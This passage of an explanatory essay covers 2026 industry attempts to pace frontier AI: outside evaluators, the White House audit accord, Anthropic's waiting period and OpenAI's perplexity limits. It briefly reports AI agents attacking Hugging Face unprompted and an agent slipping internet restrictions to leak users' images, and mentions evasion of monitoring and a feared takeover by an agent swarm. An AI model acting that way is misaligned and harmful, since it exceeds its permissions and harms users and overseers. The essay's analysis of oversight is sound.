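Olson also reports the objection that METR and Anthropic have many financial and personal ties. Many safety organisations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, use the companies' models for free, and take money from funders who focus on the risk of human extinction. Competitors might reasonably refuse to give access to an evaluator with close ties to a rival.

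Some of these ties matter more than others. Former employees are among the few people who know where to look for problems, and evaluators can hardly avoid free use of a model they are testing. Shared beliefs may be a subtler problem, since an evaluator who expects catastrophe could overrate a danger as easily as a friend of the company could underrate one. An evaluator that could lose access by displeasing the company has the clearest conflict of interest, even if it takes no money.

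Evidence from another industry suggests that letting companies choose and pay their own inspectors can change what the inspectors report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors instead. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

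AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and an outside body could assign evaluators to them. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because no instrument measures AI safety the way a meter measures pollution. Few organisations are qualified, so evaluators would be picked at random from a very short list. The list may grow, as Olson found that some people with connections in Washington were considering setting up their own evaluators.

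Even a fully independent evaluator would answer only part of the public's objection. It could tell people whether a company's account of its models is true, which would help with the complaint about openness. But the 15 percent figure in Anthropic's survey is about who makes the decisions, and although METR can report that a model is dangerous, it cannot stop Anthropic from using it.

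## The attempt of 2026 to slow down together

In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI called for slower AI development. By early December, their companies had agreed to safety audits but not to any limit on speed. OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed some training, for periods they chose themselves.

| Date | What happened | Who had to comply | Cost of a breach | Limit on speed |
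| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | Staff of frontier developers called for pacing in an open letter | Nobody | None | None |
| 12–13 September | Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators and proposed common limits | Anthropic, on evaluators only | Damage to its reputation | Proposed for later |
| 29 September | Six companies signed a White House accord on audits | The six, as a moral duty | No penalties | None |
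| October | Anthropic's draft bill leaked | Nobody unless it became law | A court could block a model | Only by blocking a model outright |
| 30 November | Amodei announced a 14-day wait and a six-week training delay | Anthropic | Damage to its reputation | A small one |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people | Nobody | Not specified | Proposed, without a number |
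| 4 December | Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied with data and other measures | Nobody | None | Proposed, without a number |

### Offers with conditions

As early as June, Anthropic had offered to stop, on terms it was unlikely to get. According to Fortune (2026), it would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company had missile treaties loosely in mind and wanted a credible way to show that everyone had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he did not think Anthropic's call for a pause was genuine.

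An offer like this carries little risk, because it takes effect only if everyone accepts. A company in a trust dilemma would make it sincerely, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could also make it safely, knowing that somebody would refuse.

In July, employees of frontier developers published an open letter calling on the industry to pace frontier development. They could not commit their employers to anything, but developers compete hard for staff, so the letter carried more weight than one from outsiders would have.

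*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported the company's appeal for a slowdown on 9 September. Two days later, Altman told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Like Anthropic in June, OpenAI did not offer to slow down alone.

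### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* over the weekend of 12 and 13 September and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had worked as a group to attack Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

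The plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Evaluators don't slow anyone down, but they would make a later promise about speed easier to believe. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests the same remedy for secrecy.

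Amodei did not want to halt training. He wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Their agreement did not commit them to anything. Musk had signed a call for a pause in 2023, in the same month that he registered xAI, so his support was weak evidence of what xAI would do. OpenAI later followed Anthropic's first step by inviting its own evaluators.

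### The president's objection

The second step needs the government's help, because antitrust law can forbid competitors from agreeing to limit their output. President Trump had already shown that he disliked the idea of slowing American companies. In May he cancelled a signing ceremony for an order on frontier AI because he objected to the text, and said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China and everyone else. He later signed a directive that relied on voluntary cooperation (Fortune, 2026). On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026).

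He also had an economic reason to object. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027, and AI shares fell in the days after the essay appeared. A president who backed a slowdown might see economic growth fall and be unable to show that the slowdown had prevented a catastrophe, even if it had.

### An accord on audits

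Two weeks later, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of controls and audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls and board oversight among the commitments, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists internal and external audits. As in accounting, a company's own staff check its work, outside auditors check it again, and the directors are responsible for the result.

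webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories left the door open to legislation. For now, as Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out, the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

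Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no penalties and leaves each company free to choose its speed. In Gan's model, the reward for speed depends on the number of labs, their impatience, how much a month's lead helps, and the size of the prize, and audits change none of these.

They could still make AI development less dangerous at a given speed. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. A common rule on speed would lower it much further. In the AI Futures Project's example, on which this scenario is based, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent.

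Gan's argument about the accord as it stands is convincing, but audits might lead to more than Gan's model allows. The model holds each lab's safety effort fixed, but a real lab's board could decide to delay a release after a bad audit. Companies used to inspectors could also adopt a speed limit sooner, since someone would have to check that they complied with it.

### A leaked bill and a second essay

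In mid-October, Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let officials block a model, but only after proving in court that a catastrophe was imminent. That would have been a poor way to slow AI development, because a company might already have used the model internally for weeks by then.

The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web.

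OpenAI's leaders were considering their own options. That month Altman presented three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed to employees, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He now wanted any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. Passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) add that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued. These positions answer two of the complaints about Anthropic's earlier lobbying.

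Under the speed limit, a developer that trains a model that advances the frontier would have to wait before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its aims match what people intend.

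The waiting period applies to internal use, where an automated AI researcher would work and where the market barely restrains companies. But the previous model can continue the research during the wait, and Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts. METR's staff could notice if the company cheated but could not stop it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström originally compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revises the comparison to slowing from 90 to 85.

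A rough calculation supports the complaint. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Under Anthropic's version, six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, less than a quarter of the extra year that Amodei thought would help greatly. Under the proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which might be enough by his standard.

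Even the longer waits would leave a lot of danger if Gan's scenario is right. In that scenario, a shared rule that adds 12 months still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. The waits would probably do less than that rule, because research would continue with older models.

### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

Hours after the second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could rise over time, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reported the plan the same day in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

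Altman and Brockman also argued that common standards would stop careful companies from falling behind. But they did not explain who would enforce the limits and gave governments no role, according to *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage. In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

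Downes is right about the present version, since a limit can always be moved if it has no number and no one to judge whether it has been crossed. But the basic design is better than that suggests, because it closely resembles the safety line in Fudenberg and Koh's model. That line rises as people learn to handle more capable AI, and two rivals can sometimes follow it without outside enforcement.

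### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit needs a measure. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability, p, to the word or part of a word that actually comes next. Then:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the three words that come next in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means that on average it is as unsure as someone guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. A limit would forbid developers to go below a certain value until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

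Basing the limit on loss has advantages over limiting computing power, which developers can get around by training more efficiently. Loss has also remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5 to start the process. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him admitting that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. But he acknowledged that the measure is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also could not check the figures, because OpenAI had tested the models on its private code.

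On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in return, offered to work on shared measures, and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises these drawbacks.

**Perplexity measures only the first stage of training.** Developers first train a model to predict text, then improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a broad measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

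**It is easy to cheat.** A developer could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.

**It could make AI less safe.** Developers who could not improve the first stage would put more effort into the second, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models with the wrong aims. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

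Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much the first drawback matters. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the best closed models behave the same way, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether they do. Developers would presumably also work harder on whatever the cap didn't cover.

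Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last comes closest to the danger both companies describe. It is also the hardest to measure, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's incompatible figures for research automation show.

### What each company gave up

OpenAI postponed its share sale, and Altman said over the weekend of Amodei's first essay that safety concerns were the reason. Anthropic did not postpone its own sale and raised about $90 billion when it went public in November. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already remarked that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public."

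The contrast makes OpenAI look a little better than it should. Postponing a share sale does not slow the development of any model, and waiting may have made financial sense while AI shares were falling. But it did spare OpenAI from answering to public shareholders at a time when it might want to slow down. Anthropic is partly protected from that pressure by its founders' votes, and it could use the money from its sale to pay for a slowdown as well as for faster development.

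Delaying training is a better sign of restraint. OpenAI said that its September pause in training and evaluating its strongest model hurt its competitive position. The pause followed several security incidents, including one in which an agent reached public chatbot services through a gap in its internet restrictions and leaked users' images. Anthropic described its six-week delay as a precaution that no particular incident had prompted. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, six weeks of progress makes those tasks about 30 percent longer. Giving up that much progress is a noticeable sacrifice, but Anthropic had just released a new model and could recover quickly.

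### The critics

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race. Others have also argued that the proposals would freeze the leaders' advantage. This criticism applies most to the audits and evaluators, because Anthropic already has them and smaller rivals would have to start paying for them.

The charge fits the two speed limits less well. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to a model that advances the frontier. If a law used the same trigger, a company in second place could start using its newest model immediately while the leader waited. OpenAI's thresholds would also hold back the leader first and let others catch up.

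Karpf objects more broadly that companies should not police themselves at all. Evaluators inside Anthropic lack the legal backing that bank supervisors have, and if they earned much less than the engineers beside them, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

Amodei replies that he wants a law too, and his second essay, which came after Karpf's criticism, is more specific about it. Until Congress passes one, though, Anthropic chooses its own pace and can change its mind. Karpf also points to a suggestion from Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could use its existing powers more aggressively. This could make careless development more expensive without waiting for Congress, though it would not set a speed limit.

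One objection is that Chinese companies would not slow down if American ones did. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on advanced chips while seeking cooperation with China on safety. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

That reply is good enough for what Anthropic has done so far. If Chinese developers are about seven months behind, a six-week delay uses up roughly a fifth of the lead. The reply is weaker for the proposed law, because waits that added 12 to 18 months could put Chinese developers ahead. A delay that long would need either China's agreement or controls that slowed Chinese developers by a similar amount.

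### How the economic models have fared

Companies would rather slow down together than alone, as the models suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for common limits, and each held back only briefly on its own. This does not show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, because they would probably say the same things in either.

Events also fit Gan's prediction that the accord would not slow anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling stronger models by November, and METR found no sign of a slowdown that month. But the companies had probably begun training those models before they signed, so this is only a weak test of the prediction.

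The simplest prisoner's dilemma fits less well, because a company in one would never hold back, and both of these companies did. Fudenberg and Koh's model can explain their restraint, because a leader in it sometimes loses very little by slowing down for a while. A company may also stop to fix a security problem because another accident would harm it more than the delay, even if it had no interest in pacing.

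There is no agreement on speed yet, so nobody has tested what happens when a company breaks one. It is too early to know whether restraint spreads to rivals, as it partly does in Gan's scenario. OpenAI answered Anthropic's much smaller step with a proposal, and any change in how fast OpenAI trains would take months to show.

Exchanging loss curves also carries a risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that rivals who learn they are close may take more risks when cutting corners is likely to decide who wins. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown each other part of their progress before agreeing on any limit.

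Better evidence should come in January, when Anthropic is due to start the training it postponed and its rivals will have had six weeks to use or give up the advantage. Parekh notes that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress that month, which may improve the chances of a law. Trump could still veto it. He told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).
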